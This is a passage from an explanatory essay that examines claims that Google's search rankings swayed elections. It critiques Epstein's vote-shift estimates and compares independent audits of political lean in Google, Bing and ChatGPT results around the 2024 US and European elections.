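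One of the SEME researchers answered Singhal in a 2018 article in The Conversation, arguing that the experiments make his first claim hard to believe. That is fair if it means only that Google could influence some voters. In response to Singhal's second claim, the researcher cites the European Union's $2.7 billion fine against Google for ranking its own services above competitors'. But the article shortens Singhal's statement to a claim that Google never re-ranked results at all. The fine shows that Google adjusted rankings for commercial advantage, not that it did so to change political opinions.

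Later disputes followed a similar course. In 2018, journalists reported on leaked emails in which Google employees discussed how the company might use search to respond to President Trump's travel ban. Google described the discussion as brainstorming that it never acted on. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote in an email to staff quoted by Fortune (2018), "We do not bias our products to favor any political agenda." In July 2024, critics accused Google of election interference because autocomplete left out the attempted assassination of Trump. Google told Fortune (2024) that it had taken no "manual action" and that its protections against predictions about political violence were out of date. Whatever its cause, a fault of this kind can affect what people search for.

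### From 95 people to millions of votes

Epstein has also tried to show that real search results were biased. In 2019, Trump wrote that Google had "manipulated" between 2.6 million and 16 million votes in favour of Hillary Clinton in 2016. In the PolitiFact fact-check *Donald Trump wrong on Google manipulating election results*, Kruzel (2019) traced the claim to a paper by Epstein, whose own range was 2.6 million to 10.4 million. Epstein told Kruzel that he had never said Google deliberately manipulated the election.

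For the paper, researchers recruited 95 people, 21 of them undecided, and collected their election searches over the 25 days before the vote. Workers on a crowdsourcing site rated the results for bias and, on average, judged that they favoured Clinton. Experts told Kruzel that the paper did not define bias clearly or explain how it turned these ratings into votes. Twenty-one undecided people are also too few to show what undecided voters across the country saw, though a small panel might be enough to detect a lean in common results.

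The upper estimate is also hard to reconcile with Epstein's experiments. If one biased search moves 6% to 7% of undecided voters, as in the Trump–Clinton experiment, shifting 10.4 million votes would require about 160 million undecided voters, more people than voted in 2016. If the estimate refers to the change in margin instead of the number of people who switched, it would still require about 80 million. Repeated searches could lower these numbers, but not close to a plausible number of undecided voters.

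The researchers also discarded the results of people who used Gmail, because those results were less biased. They suspected that Google had identified these participants and shown them neutral results. This is possible, but if researchers treat unbiased results as a sign of concealment, almost no result could count against their theory.

Epstein's group has since built much larger panels, which are better for detecting targeted bias than a regulator's own searches. *The Video Manipulation Effect (VME)* reports that in 2020 the group collected content from 1,735 voters in four swing states and found bias that was "perhaps" enough to have shifted millions of votes. It adds that after three senators wrote to Google, the company turned off the bias in Georgia before the January 2021 Senate elections. Even if the results did change after the letter, the letter may not have been the cause, because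 the candidates and the news had changed too. By March 2025, the group was monitoring more than 16,000 voters in all 50 states, but it wrote that it could not yet say exactly how much similarly biased content voters see.

### Do real rankings lean?

Independent audits have found that search results lean in different directions, partly because the audits define a lean differently. For *Search engines in polarized media environment* (2025), Makhortykh, Rohrbach and colleagues collected about 306,000 results from Google and Bing before the 2024 American election. They used automated browsers in several states to search for both parties' candidates and for neutral phrases such as "elections united states". A database that rates news outlets classed about half of the news sources in the results as left-leaning and between 15% and 35% as right-leaning. Of the ten most common outlets, only Fox News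 leaned right.

Damião, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models before major elections*, studied the same election and counted which issues appeared in web addresses and headlines. When they searched for the most important election issues, 83% of Google's issue results were on topics that mattered more to Republican voters, or 62% excluding the economy. Results from Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yahoo were more balanced.

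Both findings can be true because the studies classify articles differently. If a left-leaning newspaper criticized Trump's immigration policy, Makhortykh and colleagues would count the article as a left-leaning source, while Damião and colleagues would count it as a Republican issue. Neither count shows whether the article would make a reader more likely to vote for Trump. Damião and colleagues did not measure tone, though they cite evidence that even negative attention to a party or issue can affect votes.

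They also audited the 2024 European Parliament election in five countries. Google mentioned radical-right parties and politicians far more often than others. Their share of political mentions was about 30 percentage points above their share in the polls and 17 points above their share of media coverage. The second gap is smaller because newspapers already gave these parties more attention than their poll numbers would suggest. The ChatGPT answers they collected also overrepresented the radical right relative to the polls, but not relative to the media.

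*Auditing Google's Search Algorithm* (2024) compares Google's news results with a separate collection of news and finds a slight lean to the left. Right-leaning outlets also tended to appear lower on the page in the United States, but there was no significant pattern in Britain. After adjusting for each outlet's popularity, the researchers found no significant link between its politics and how many results it received. Google may therefore be passing on a lean that exists among widely read American outlets rather than adding its own, though that would still affect what people read.

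What people search for also affects the political lean of their results. Makhortykh and colleagues found that searching for Republican candidates raised the odds of seeing a right-leaning outlet by about half in ordinary results and roughly tripled them in Google's block of news stories. By contrast, *Algorithmic Misjudgement in Google Search Results* (2024) describes earlier research in which people from different political groups typed different queries but received very similar results.

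The lean in the news block could also change quickly. On 3 November 2024, the share of left-leaning outlets was 13.5 percentage points higher for searches about Democrats than for searches about Republicans. The next day, it was 17.8 points lower. The margin formula assumes that a voter sees the same bias throughout the campaign, and swings like this make that less likely, at least for news.

None of these audits measured whether the top results made one candidate look better, as the top results in Epstein and Robertson's experiment did. A real page that mixes outlets from both sides is probably much closer to balanced than Kadoodle's first page was. To put a real ranking into the formula, researchers would need to collect the pages that undecided voters see, have people from both parties rate how each page portrays the candidates, and test that order in an experiment.
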